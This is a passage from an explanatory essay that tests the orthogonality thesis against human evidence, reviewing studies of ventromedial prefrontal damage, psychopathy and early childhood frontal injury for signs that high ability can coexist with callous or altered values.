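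As a group, the patients seem to have mildly unstable values rather than missing ones. In *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of studies of vmPFC damage, Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023) describe these effects as small and note that the patients still make decisions readily. The experimenters had also picked items of nearly equal appeal, which people are most likely to waver between. Wavering is not specific to vmPFC damage either, since patients with other frontal damage went against their own rankings in 9.1% of the single choices. A few extra inconsistent choices about chocolate seem unlikely to explain what happened to EVR.

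### Looking for different values

The objection that brain damage abolishes a patient's values therefore seems too strong, at least for everyday goods. But the fact that patients still rank these goods doesn't show that their ranking has changed. None of these studies compared patients' choices with the ones they made before the injury, so the best available evidence of a changed ranking would be a stable difference from other people's choices.

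Someone who was more impatient or more willing to take risks, because he cared less about next year or about losing his savings, might behave rather like EVR. According to Messimeris and colleagues, some studies found that vmPFC patients were more likely than other people to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later, and others found no difference. Several studies found that the patients took more risks, others found no effect, and one found that they took more risks with losses and fewer with gains. The reviewers suggest that the patients' inconsistent choices may partly explain why the findings disagree.

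Patients may also weigh the features of an option differently. Messimeris and colleagues report that vmPFC patients weighed the visual, conceptual and emotional qualities of artworks differently from other people, but weighed the features of houses in the usual way. Pelletier and Fellows (2019), in *A Critical Role for Human Ventromedial Frontal Lobe in Value Comparison*, offer a possible explanation. They had 12 vmPFC patients judge artificial objects with several features, and concluded that the damage impairs valuation when an object's worth depends on how its features combine. For example, someone who can't see that a nice shirt and a nice tie clash might buy an odd outfit without having odd taste. An unusual choice of this kind may therefore reflect poor judgment of what an option is worth.

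Consistent choices can be misleading too. Schneider and Koenigs describe a 2017 experiment in which people ate one food until they were sated with it. Comparison participants then chose it less, but vmPFC patients kept choosing it. These patients would do well on a consistency test because they chose the same food before and after the meal. But their choices no longer reflected what the food was worth to them at the time, apparently because they were choosing out of habit.

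### Moral dilemmas and unfair offers

The best-known evidence that vmPFC damage changes values in a morally important way is a 2007 study by Michael Koenigs and his colleagues. They used dilemmas like the footbridge case, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Patients with vmPFC damage were more willing than healthy people or people with other brain damage to approve of killing one person to save several. Philosophers call this the *utilitarian* answer, after the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences.

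*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, which surveys research on both kinds of injury, reports that vmPFC patients differ from healthy people on moral dilemmas that involve seriously injuring someone with one's own hands. They usually answer other moral dilemmas normally, such as whether to cheat on one's taxes. People who suffer the damage as adults also reject harming others for their own benefit about as firmly as healthy people do.

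*Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* describes two ways to reach the utilitarian answer. A person may feel horror at the idea of pushing the man and overrule it by reasoning, or may feel little horror to begin with. The evidence favours the second explanation for the patients. They answer these dilemmas faster than other people, which doesn't suggest that they are overruling a strong feeling, and their skin responses are weaker. They may care no more than anyone else about the five people on the track but be less troubled by the death of the man who is pushed.

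If the patients had really become utilitarians, they should also play the *ultimatum game* differently. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. If the proposer has £10 and offers £2, a utilitarian should accept, because the two players then have £10 between them rather than nothing. Anyone who cares only about money should accept too. Yet *The role of social cognition in decision making* (Frith and Singer, 2008) reports that most people refuse offers of less than a third of the total.

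Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that vmPFC patients refused unfair offers in the ultimatum game even more often than comparison participants did. Frith and Singer point out that this runs opposite to the dilemma results. In the dilemmas, the patients favour the greater total even when it means killing an imaginary man, but in the game they refuse a small share of £10, which leaves both players with nothing. "More utilitarian" describes only the dilemma choices, and "more selfish" fits neither result very well, because refusing costs the patients money.

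A stronger attachment to fairness is one candidate for a single changed value that could explain both findings. It would account for the refusals, but it conflicts with how vmPFC patients play two other games. In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has to accept the result. Healthy people typically give away about 20%. In the trust game, a player receives money from a partner and decides how much to return. Schneider and Koenigs report that vmPFC patients gave less than other people in the first game and repaid less in the second.

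Reduced concern for other people is a better explanation. It would make pushing the man less distressing and explain the small gifts and repayments. It might also make refusal easier, since the patient would mind less about costing the proposer £8. But it doesn't explain why he would give up £2 to do so, unless he was also angrier than usual or cared less about the £2. Schneider and Koenigs note that vmPFC patients show less guilt and empathy but more anger and frustration. Anger could explain the refusals, but then at least two things would have changed, since the patient would be both angrier and less concerned for others.

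A simpler explanation is that the patients respond weakly to whatever is not in front of them. The man on the footbridge is imaginary, and the £2 is only a number until it is paid. Patients refused fewer unfair offers when the experimenters made the money more visible and immediate, which supports this explanation. But it doesn't explain why the number of people on the track still counts, since those five are as imaginary as the man on the bridge. If the explanation is right, the patients have kept their goals, but those goals influence their choices less when the outcome is distant or abstract. That is much closer to a deficit than to a new value, and it would make long-term plans harder to carry out.

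A version of Ann and Ben's shopping trip could help to decide the matter. The two goods would be money for the patient and money for a stranger instead of apples and juice, and the experimenter would vary how much the stranger gained for each pound the patient gave up. A patient with unstable concern for others would be generous on one trial and mean on the next, and would tend to violate GARP. A patient who consistently gave less than other people at every price would satisfy GARP, and would be a much better example of different values than anyone in the existing studies. A patient who kept all the money on every trial would also satisfy GARP, because his choices would perfectly maximize his own money.

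## Psychopathy: near-average intelligence with little concern for others

People with psychopathy might have a consistently low regard for others, which the studies of frontal damage could not show in their patients. Their callousness usually appears by adolescence and lasts for decades, so it is unlikely to resemble the inconsistent preferences that patients with vmPFC damage showed for chocolate bars. Many people with psychopathy also score near the average on intelligence tests.

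Psychopathy doesn't begin with an injury, so researchers can't compare people before and after they became callous. Psychopathy is therefore relevant to the possibility claim, that a mind can combine high ability with callous values, but hardly relevant to the component claim.

### How psychologists score it

The standard instrument is the revised Psychopathy Checklist (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare designed for use with prisoners. An assessor interviews the person, reads the file on their history, and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2. Totals run from 0 to 40, and researchers commonly use 30 as the cut-off for psychopathy. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, set out the usual division into two factors and four facets:

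| Factor | Facet | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpersonal | manipulating people, pathological lying |
| 1 | Affective | callousness, shallow emotions |
| 2 | Lifestyle | irresponsibility, impulsiveness |
| 2 | Antisocial | crime, poor control of behaviour |

Estimates of the prevalence of psychopathy range from about 1% to 4.5% among adults and from 10% to 35% among offenders. The cut-off for classifying someone as a psychopath is a convention, since psychopathic traits seem to vary by degree, like height.

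The checklist suits the argument about intelligence and values poorly in two ways. The affective facet, which is the closest to a lack of concern for others, contributes at most 8 of the 40 points. A man could in principle score 32 with zero on that facet, although this is unlikely because scores on the facets tend to rise together. The checklist also includes items such as impulsiveness, irresponsibility and a lack of long-term goals, so people with high scores are partly selected for running their lives badly. A cold but disciplined person who obeyed the law would be a much better example of the agent that the orthogonality thesis describes, but would probably score well below 30.

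Jennifer Skeem and David Cooke argued that criminal conduct is a consequence of psychopathy and shouldn't count towards the diagnosis. Other researchers use questionnaires that also measure boldness (social dominance and resilience under stress), but critics doubt that boldness has much to do with psychopathy.

### The correlation with intelligence

The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, listed "good intelligence" among its features. Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* by combining 105 correlations between psychopathy and IQ from earlier research. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two scores have no straight-line relationship.

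| Measure | Correlation with IQ |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy overall | −.07 |
| Interpersonal facet | +.14 |
| Affective facet | −.16 |
| Lifestyle facet | −.05 (not significant) |
| Antisocial facet | −.12 (not significant) |
| Boldness | +.15 |

Squaring the overall correlation gives .005, so psychopathy and IQ share only about 0.5% of their variation. If both traits follow a bell curve, people two standard deviations above average in psychopathy, roughly the top 2%, should have an average IQ of about 98. About 44% of them should score above 100, compared with 50% of the general population. Psychopathic people are not noticeably less intelligent than others, but Cleckley was wrong if he meant that they are more intelligent.

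The results for the facets may explain his impression. Charming and manipulative people, whose charm a psychiatrist would easily notice in conversation, had slightly higher IQs, while callous people had slightly lower ones. By the same calculation, someone two standard deviations above average on the affective facet should have an IQ about five points below average. This is slight evidence against the idea that intelligence and concern for others vary independently, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't require that, and a correlation of −.16 is weak enough that many people could be both clever and callous.

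The results behind these averages vary widely between studies. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues attributed about 83% of the variation in the overall results to real differences between the studies rather than chance. The correlation was −.19 in samples of women and −.03 in samples of men. They did not expect this difference and want other researchers to replicate it before anyone relies on it.

Many of the participants were prisoners, and researchers often exclude prisoners with very low IQ scores. This narrows the range of IQ in the sample, which could make the correlation look weaker than it is, because small differences in IQ can't explain much about how people differ in anything else. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. In a sample with two-thirds of the usual spread in IQ, the standard correction would change −.07 to about −.10, which is still small.

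Prison also selects people in ways that this correction doesn't cover. If callousness and low intelligence each make a person more likely to go to prison, prisoners who aren't callous will be more likely than other people to have low IQs. Callous prisoners will then seem intelligent by comparison, which would hide a negative correlation. But if intelligent psychopaths are unusually good at avoiding arrest, the studies will have missed them, and the true correlation could be closer to zero or even positive. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that the overall correlation did not differ significantly between institutional, clinical and community samples, so neither kind of selection seems likely to be hiding a strong relationship.

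### Knowing right from wrong

A callous person with a normal IQ might still not understand morality. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested this with a task that developmental psychologists had used with children. Most young children say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. They distinguish *moral* rules, which protect people from harm, from *conventional* rules, which depend on somebody's authority.

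Blair gave the task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten others. The psychopathic group tended to say that breaking either kind of rule would be wrong even if the authorities allowed it. Blair had expected the opposite, that they would treat moral rules as conventional. The psychopathic group was also less likely than the others to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair suggested that they couldn't tell the two kinds of rule apart and condemned every violation because they wanted to seem reformed.

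But if that is why they condemned everything, the task can't show whether they were unable to make the distinction or just chose the safest answer. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl dealt with this problem by giving 109 prisoners a list of acts and telling them in advance how many would be wrong even without a rule against them, so the prisoners could not simply condemn every act. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts, but IQ and some facets of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

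Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser had reached a similar conclusion in 2010 with dilemmas like the footbridge case. Psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people showed much the same pattern of judgments, and all were more reluctant to approve of harm done with one's own hands. The psychopathic group had only 14 members, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The paper's title, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, goes further than the experiment, which tested only whether they knew right from wrong.

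Other research does compare what people judge to be right with what they choose. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a paper on psychopathy and moral decisions, interprets this research as evidence that psychopathic people may recognise moral matters without acting on that recognition. This looks like moral knowledge without the usual motivation, and it is better evidence than EVR's case, because EVR neglected his own interests as much as anyone else's. But Kennett and Fine's objection still applies to the laboratory tasks, because a prisoner who sorts a list of acts correctly isn't judging anything he is about to do.

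### Seeing another person's point of view

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what other people think, want and feel. Song and colleagues combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on theory-of-mind tasks, with a correlation of −.126. The deficit was no larger for inferring feelings than for inferring thoughts and intentions, which counts against the popular picture of psychopaths as people who understand others well but don't care about them. Song and colleagues suggest that much psychopathic flattery and deceit may not depend on a deep understanding of the victim.

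The impairment is too small to explain much. Similar analyses have found correlations of about .5 for schizophrenia and about .2 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The correlation was −.107 and not statistically significant in prisons, forensic settings and psychiatric institutions, which have the most people with severe psychopathy, but it did not differ significantly from the correlation in the general community. Most of the individual studies were too small to detect an effect of this size reliably.

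Perhaps psychopathic people can take another point of view but don't do so unless they have a reason to. *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers, 2018) tested this in 106 men at a high-security prison. Each man looked at a picture of a human figure standing in a room with dots on the walls. On some trials he reported how many dots he could see, and on others how many the figure could see. Sometimes the figure faced away from some of the dots, so the two answers differed.

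When people report how many dots they can see in a picture, most are slower if a figure in the picture sees a different number, as if they couldn't help registering the figure's view. Men with higher PCL-R scores showed less of this interference, and men who showed less of it also tended to have more assault charges. But when men with higher scores had to report the figure's view, their own view interfered about as much as it did for anyone else. The results suggest that psychopathic people can take another person's perspective but are less likely to do so automatically.

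It is doubtful that the dot task measures perspective-taking. Langton (2018), in *I Don't See It Your Way*, replaced the figure with photographs of people and then with a real person sitting in the room. Participants were still slower when the numbers differed, even when a barrier stopped the other person from seeing the dots. Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018), in *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, found as much interference in non-social conditions as in social ones. The figure may simply draw people's attention to one side of the room, as an arrow would. In that case, the psychopathic prisoners were better at ignoring a distracting cue, and the experiment is evidence about their attention rather than how they consider other people's perspectives.

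### An empathy switch?

Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and their colleagues found something similar with brain scans in 2013. They showed 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 comparison participants films of one hand touching another, for example lovingly or painfully. Watching such films usually activates some of the brain regions that are active when people are touched themselves. This response was weaker in the offenders. But the difference between the groups shrank considerably when the researchers told everyone to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling. The Scientist's *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize* quotes Keysers as saying that these offenders "have a switch to turn it on and off", which seems to be off by default.

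If that is right, psychopathic people have the capacity that ordinary concern for others requires and just don't often use it. This would support premise 2 of the argument from patients, which says that these people are unusual in their values and not because they lack a capacity. But a response that is weak only without instructions can't by itself make someone callous. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence that autistic people's responses can also be weak without instructions and fairly normal with them. Autism is not a disorder of callousness, so something else must distinguish the two groups. Perhaps autistic people care about others' feelings once they notice them, while psychopathic people notice them and don't care.

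In a larger experiment than Meffert's, instructing psychopathic prisoners to take another person's perspective did not produce a normal brain response. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, while they looked at pictures of painful injuries. When the high scorers imagined the injury happening to themselves, the regions involved in pain and empathy responded in the usual way, but the response was abnormal when they imagined it happening to someone else. The results may differ because Meffert's participants had to try to share a feeling, while Decety's had only to imagine the other person's situation.

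The high scorers also showed more activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, when they imagined other people in pain. Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Different patterns of connectivity between brain regions involved in empathic arousal* (2025), a summary of the experiment for the public, reports the researchers' suggestion that some psychopathic people may find others' pain rewarding. This would be much stronger evidence of unusual values than indifference, because someone who enjoys other people's pain has a reason to seek it out. But the ventral striatum also responds to striking events that aren't pleasant, so its activity doesn't establish that the prisoners enjoyed anything. A better test would be whether they'd give up money to see more of the pictures.

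Brain scans can be hard to interpret even when the participants do well on the task. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* discusses a study of adolescents with conduct problems and callous traits, whose amygdala responded weakly while they judged what a cartoon character would feel. The researchers averaged the response over the whole trial, so the weakness could have come from the adolescents' first reaction to the picture or from the judgment itself. It would suggest that they worked out other people's feelings abnormally only if it occurred during the judgment.

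### Learning from punishment

Psychopathic offenders often repeat acts that have already cost them a good deal. Blair and his colleagues studied this in 2004 with a simple game, which Berg, an AI researcher, describes in an essay on psychopathy and AI, *Computational signatures of psychopathy* (2022). It works like this:

1. One of eight numbers appears on a screen, and the player either presses a key or does nothing.
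2. Pressing for four of the numbers wins 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points. Pressing for the other four loses the same amounts.
3. Each number appears ten times, so the player can learn by trial and error which ones to avoid.

The psychopathic players made about as many *omission errors* (failing to press for a winning number) as the others, and both groups made fewer when the reward was larger. But the psychopathic players made far more *passive-avoidance errors* (pressing for a losing number), and unlike the others, they were no better at avoiding the largest losses than the smallest.

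Berg argues that this difficulty explains much of the antisocial side of psychopathy. On his account, toddlers are often violent, and most learn to stop because hostility leads to rejection and loneliness. A child who learns poorly from such punishments will keep hitting people. Berg attributes the callous side to weak automatic perspective-taking, relying largely on the dot task. If he is right about both, psychopathic people have impaired learning and attention, and their callousness is a symptom of these deficits rather than a value.

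Joseph Newman and David Kosson found evidence for an attentional explanation in 1986. In their experiment, psychopathic prisoners made more passive-avoidance errors than other prisoners when they could both win and lose money. When they could only lose it, they did as well as the other prisoners. Evidently they could learn from punishment, but less well while pursuing a reward. Newman came to think that psychopathic people have trouble shifting attention from whatever they are pursuing to anything else, including another person's distress.

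### Broken parts or unusual settings

A commenter on Berg's essay objected to words such as "deficit" and "impaired", because someone who dislikes scary films doesn't have a deficit in enjoying them. Similarly, the brains of psychopathic people may have the same parts as everyone else's, with some of them set unusually. If they find most things less unpleasant than other people do, losing points will bother them less, and they may press the key because it's fun to see what happens. This counts as an error only because the experimenters assumed that everyone wanted to maximise points. In another game, in which fear of losses made ordinary players do worse, the psychopathic players might well score higher.

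The commenter explains weak perspective-taking in the same way. Most people find it rewarding to think about what others feel, so they do it constantly and it becomes a habit. Someone who finds it less rewarding will practise less and, over the years, develop a weaker habit. The poor performance would then result from a difference in what the person found rewarding. On this view, a kinder upbringing with no punishments would still leave a psychopathic child psychopathic. The commenter cites twin and adoption studies, which find that growing up in the same family has little effect on how alike people are as adults.

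The results of the points game are harder to explain with a single dial. If losses merely bothered the psychopathic players less, they should still have avoided a loss of 2,000 points more often than a loss of 1. They weren't indifferent to points either, since larger rewards improved their choices. The explanation therefore needs at least two dials, one for gains and one for losses, with the second turned almost to zero. But Newman and Kosson's prisoners avoided losses well when there was nothing to win. A defender could say that the prospect of winning outweighed the losses, but that is close to Newman's explanation.

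The evidence can be divided by whether the behaviour harms the psychopath himself or only other people. A player who presses for a losing number loses points, and an offender who repeats a crime that led to prison loses his freedom. Unless he doesn't mind these losses, he is failing by his own standards, and "deficit" is a fair word. Ignoring a stranger's pain does him little or no harm. If he can recognise the pain, imagine the same injury to himself and feel something, as Decety's prisoners apparently could, then he seems to have most of the capacities that concern requires but to give other people very little weight. That is close to what Bostrom means by an agent with a different goal.

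A psychopathic man's choices would also have to be consistent to show that he has a stable ranking of outcomes. Michael Koenigs, Michael Kruepke and Newman gave prisoners the ultimatum and dictator games in 2010. Psychopathic men with low anxiety gave away less money and refused more unfair offers than non-psychopathic men did. Patients with vmPFC damage show the same pattern, and in both groups a lack of concern for others explains the small gifts better than the refusals. The study included only six low-anxiety psychopathic men, and it didn't vary the price of generosity to test whether their rankings were stable.

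### Larsen's case against the diagnosis

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who wrote *Psychopathy Unmasked*, thinks there is very little here to explain because experiments have refuted or failed to support nearly every claim about psychopathy, The Common Reader reports. He says that people with the diagnosis perform like everyone else in empathy experiments, and that measurements of their skin conductance, heart rate and brain activity don't show the shallow emotions the checklist describes. He makes the same argument about impulse control. He also disputes the standard example, the serial killer Ted Bundy, whom he describes as socially awkward and as having had delusions and low self-esteem.

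Some of the evidence favours him. The correlation between psychopathy and theory of mind among people in prisons and psychiatric institutions could be zero. *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking*, a study of women in prison, found no significant relationship between psychopathy scores and how strongly brain regions responded to other people's pain. The scores were related only to how activity in different regions rose and fell together, a subtler difference that is harder to connect to callous conduct.

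Across all samples, the correlation between psychopathy and theory of mind is small but reliably different from zero, so "entirely indistinguishable", the phrase The Common Reader quotes from Larsen about the empathy experiments, is too strong. Song and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis that found psychopathic people somewhat worse at recognising emotions, mainly from faces. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Psychopathy linked to fear-specific reductions in brain activity when taking another’s perspective* describes offenders who had trouble identifying fear, happiness and sadness, although only fear was associated with reduced brain activity. Jeannette Cooperman, the columnist at The Common Reader, suggests that the tests may be too simple to tell real empathy from a good imitation. Dolan (2026), in *Psychopathic traits are linked to a lack of physical and emotional connection*,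 reports on a study of face-to-face conversations that supports her to some extent. People with psychopathic traits seemed to have trouble sharing another person's emotions even when they could identify them, and the researchers thought that empathy might work differently in live interactions than in clinical tests.

Cooperman points out that if Larsen is right, the people we call psychopaths know exactly what their victims feel and could control themselves, but choose not to. In the orthogonality debate, this would remove the deficit objection, because psychopaths would have ordinary abilities and cruel aims. But it would also remove the main scientific reason for thinking that they have distinctive values. If their emotions are normal, only their conduct sets them apart, and people commit crimes for many reasons unrelated to a lack of concern for others, such as addiction or debt.

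### "Successful" psychopaths

Even a callous person with ordinary emotions fully supports the possibility claim only if he is good at getting what he wants. Prisoners are poor evidence of this ability, because most of them presumably wanted to stay out of prison. Antisocial people as a group also do badly on tests of *executive function*, which covers planning, switching between rules and holding back habitual responses. Alex Morgan and Scott Lilienfeld combined 39 studies in 2000 and found that antisocial groups scored about 0.6 standard deviations below comparison groups. James Ogilvie and his colleagues' 2011 meta-analysis of 126 studies found a gap of 0.44.

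Those figures cover antisocial people in general, including delinquents and people with antisocial personality disorder, which is diagnosed mainly from conduct. Only a small minority of people with that diagnosis reach the cut-off for psychopathy. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a slight negative relationship between intelligence and the impulsive and antisocial factor of psychopathy (−.09), but almost none between intelligence and the interpersonal and affective factor (.01). So poor planning may be linked more to being impulsive and getting into trouble than to being cold.

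*Psychopathic Personality*, a review of the field, notes that popular portrayals range from impulsive, violent criminals to executives who scheme their way to the top. Researchers have looked for the second kind outside prison. In 2001, Sharon Ishikawa and her colleagues recruited psychopathic men through temporary employment agencies in Los Angeles and compared those with criminal convictions to 13 without. The men without convictions did better on the card-sorting test of executive function than both the convicted men and ordinary volunteers, and their hearts reacted more strongly to stress. This fits the idea that some psychopathic people have the self-control to avoid being caught. But the group was small, and its members were only modestly successful, since they had avoided conviction but were doing temporary work.

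In 2010, Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Hare reported PCL-R scores for 203 professionals whose companies had picked them for management training. About 4% scored 30 or more. Colleagues rated people with higher scores as more creative and better at strategy and communication, but also as worse managers and team players who had accomplished less overall. The high scorers had kept good jobs, which most people with such scores don't, so they are some of the best human evidence that callousness and practical competence can go together. However, their employers may have mistaken charm for some of that competence, since the ratings were highest for the qualities that are easiest to display in a meeting.

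## Frontal damage in early childhood: ability develops while moral learning fails

Nobody has established what makes people psychopathic, so we can learn little from psychopathy about how everyone else comes to care about others. Frontal injuries in early childhood are more informative, because doctors usually know roughly where the damage is and when it happened. EVR had more than 30 years of ordinary moral experience before his tumour, whereas a child injured in infancy has had almost none, so any moral understanding the child gains later has to develop in a damaged brain.

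In 1999, Steven Anderson, Antonio Damásio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa described two young adults whose frontal lobes were damaged before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over the first, a 20-year-old woman, when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but by the age of three she hardly responded to punishment. She later stole from her family, lied constantly and attacked people, and by 14 she had to enter the first of several treatment facilities. She had a baby at 18 and was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The second patient, a 23-year-old man, had an operation at three months to remove a tumour from his right frontal lobe. He had only mild trouble in his first years at school and managed to graduate, but then spent his days watching television, ran up large debts, stole clumsily and sometimes assaulted people. Neither patient could keep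 a job or showed any remorse.

Their upbringing is unlikely to explain this. Both grew up in stable homes with college-educated parents who devoted a lot of time to them, and their siblings behaved normally. Low intelligence doesn't explain it either. Both had normal scores for general knowledge, mental arithmetic, verbal reasoning and memory, and they did better than about three-quarters of people at copying designs with blocks.

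### Failing the tests that EVR passed

The Iowa researchers gave both patients four of the tests on which EVR had done well. Unlike EVR, the patients suggested few ways to resolve a social difficulty and gave little thought to how a decision would affect other people.

In one of the four tests, patients consider whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Examiners score their reasons, not their answer, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. At the two *preconventional* stages, people judge an act by whether it avoids punishment or serves their own interests. At the two *conventional* stages, they judge it by what other people expect or the law requires, and at the two *postconventional* stages, by principles that can override the law. Both patients reasoned at the preconventional level, which is typical of ten-year-olds. EVR had reached the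 border between the conventional and postconventional levels, according to a review of 27 studies, *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury* (Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues, 2021).

On the Iowa Gambling Task, the two patients did as badly as people injured in adulthood. They kept choosing the decks that lose money overall, and their skin conductance didn't rise before a risky choice, although it responded normally to a sudden loud noise. But their conduct was worse than that of the more than 25 patients with adult injuries the Iowa group had studied. Those patients generally didn't steal or attack anyone, and their behavior mostly harmed themselves.

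Two patients described earlier by Price, Daffner and colleagues (1990), in *The Comportmental Learning Disabilities of Early Frontal Lobe Damage*, complicate the contrast. One of them, G.K., suffered frontal damage around birth and had an IQ of 96. Over ten years he entered psychiatric hospitals 27 times and prison eight times. He once slipped out of a locked ward, scratched an attendant's car with broken glass, signed his own name, and later denied everything. Yet he gave the conventional answer that the man should steal the drug because "human life is more important than money". His reasoning about his own life was more primitive. After he got a vulnerable woman pregnant, his main worry was that her father might kill him. G.K. had apparently acquired some moral knowledge that he didn't apply to himself, much like a patient injured in adulthood.

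The other patient, M.H., was four when a car hit her, and her IQ was 78. She said that the man shouldn't steal the drug because he would end up in the electric chair.

### A boy who planned ahead

*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a 14-year-old, B.W., whose left vmPFC had formed abnormally before birth. His verbal IQ was 94 and his performance IQ was 116. His parents said he had a "cause and effect problem" between the ages of seven and nine, when he would repeat an act the day after they punished him for it. He learned nothing on the gambling task, and his moral reasoning was preconventional.

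B.W. was better than the other patients at pursuing what he wanted. He stole biscuits and sold them to other children, and persuaded friends to take money from their parents' purses. At 11 he spent a week in hospital after threatening suicide and saying he heard voices, and used his stay to bargain for a mobile phone, an electric scooter and his own bedroom. He later said that he had never meant to harm himself and had heard no voices. After his father restrained him to protect a sibling, B.W. waited until the next day and hit his father on the head from behind with a wrench.

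The boy got possessions by trade, persuasion and deceit, which comes close to meeting Armstrong's test for having a goal. Wanting a phone was ordinary for a boy, but other people's interests restrained him unusually little. He is a limited example of a capable agent with callous values, because he had trouble planning on a laboratory puzzle and his schemes led to arrest as well as new possessions.

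B.W. had learned some morality. Like his siblings, he judged moral violations to be worse than breaches of convention, and he gave pain as a reason not to punch someone. But when asked why he shouldn't break a swing, he mentioned detention.

### Self-serving judgments

The largest test of whether age at injury matters was *Arrested development* (Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues, 2014), which compared four groups' answers to hypothetical scenarios. According to *Egocentric, Thief and/or Murderer* (Ulu, 2014), the groups were eight people who had suffered vmPFC damage at 16 or younger, nine with early damage elsewhere in the brain, six with vmPFC damage suffered in adulthood, and 12 healthy people.

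The important scenarios were *self-serving* ones, in which a person would gain by breaking a moral rule or hurting somebody, with no greater good at stake. Examples include putting false information on a CV, passing off personal expenses as business expenses to save tax, and pushing an annoying boss off a building. People with early vmPFC damage approved of these acts more often than any other group, while those with adult damage rarely did, like healthy people. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) reports that approval was most common after damage before the age of five, followed by damage at school age. This trend is tentative because the two age groups together had only eight patients.

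The early-damage group gave normal answers to dilemmas such as whether to lie to save others from physical harm. The researchers concluded that these patients appreciate other people's welfare but give it too little weight against their own interests. Psychopathic offenders in an earlier study had shown the same self-serving pattern. The normal answers suggest that the patients have different values rather than simply failing to understand morality, since a person who didn't grasp that harm matters would have little reason to lie to prevent it.

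However, each question took the form "Would you … in order to …?" An impulsive person who knows that cheating on tax is wrong but expects to do it anyway could truthfully answer yes. Researchers could better distinguish a lack of moral knowledge from a lack of motivation by asking separately whether the act was wrong and whether the person would do it.

### How moral learning might fail

The usual explanation combines Damásio's somatic marker hypothesis with James Blair's work on how children learn not to hurt people. It goes roughly like this:

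1. A child grabs a toy. The other child cries and a parent scolds.
2. Both reactions are unpleasant. As Decety (2011) explains Blair's theory, most people find another person's distress aversive, so the tears punish the child even if no adult is watching.
3. The child's brain links grabbing toys with the unpleasant feeling. Blair's later work, which *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* reviews, assigns much of this learning to the amygdala. In Damásio's account, the vmPFC helps to revive the feeling later.
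4. After many such episodes, the thought of grabbing a toy feels bad in advance. When a parent says that stealing is wrong, the words describe something the child already feels.
5. In a child with vmPFC damage, the scolding may be unpleasant at the time, but the feeling doesn't return at the next temptation. The child can learn the sentence "stealing is wrong" without its having much influence.

Vocabulary and arithmetic can still develop, presumably because they depend mainly on other brain regions and other kinds of feedback. The 1999 patients' skin responses fit step 5 well, since the patients reacted to an unpleasant noise but not in anticipation of a loss.

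The explanation also makes sense of the apparent contradiction that these patients talk about morality largely in terms of punishment, yet punishment hardly changes what they do. They must have learned as a matter of fact that adults punish stealing, but they seem not to feel dread early enough for it to stop them.

But the evidence doesn't establish that a missing emotional signal is the original problem. Boes and colleagues suggest that early damage might disrupt the development of distant regions that normally exchange signals with the vmPFC. Misconduct might also slow moral learning by depriving a child of friends. The woman in the 1999 study spent much of her adolescence in institutions and had no friends, so she missed many of the arguments in which teenagers learn to see another person's side.

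### Weak points in the evidence

The description "normal intelligence" overstates the abilities of most of these patients. Both people in the 1999 study did very badly on the Tower of Hanoi, a disc-moving puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead. Price and colleagues showed G.K. and M.H. four plants, two healthy and two dying, which had received different combinations of plant food, water and leaf lotion. Neither patient could work out that only the food mattered. They then heard directions intended for a lost driver, which contained four ambiguities. G.K. found two, about as many as a typical 12-year-old, and M.H. said the directions were fine.

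These failures matter because moral learning requires foresight and the ability to take another person's point of view. A child who can't predict an act's consequences may learn little from being told that it hurts people. The patients also neglected their own interests, as EVR did, so the problem looks like a general difficulty in learning from consequences.

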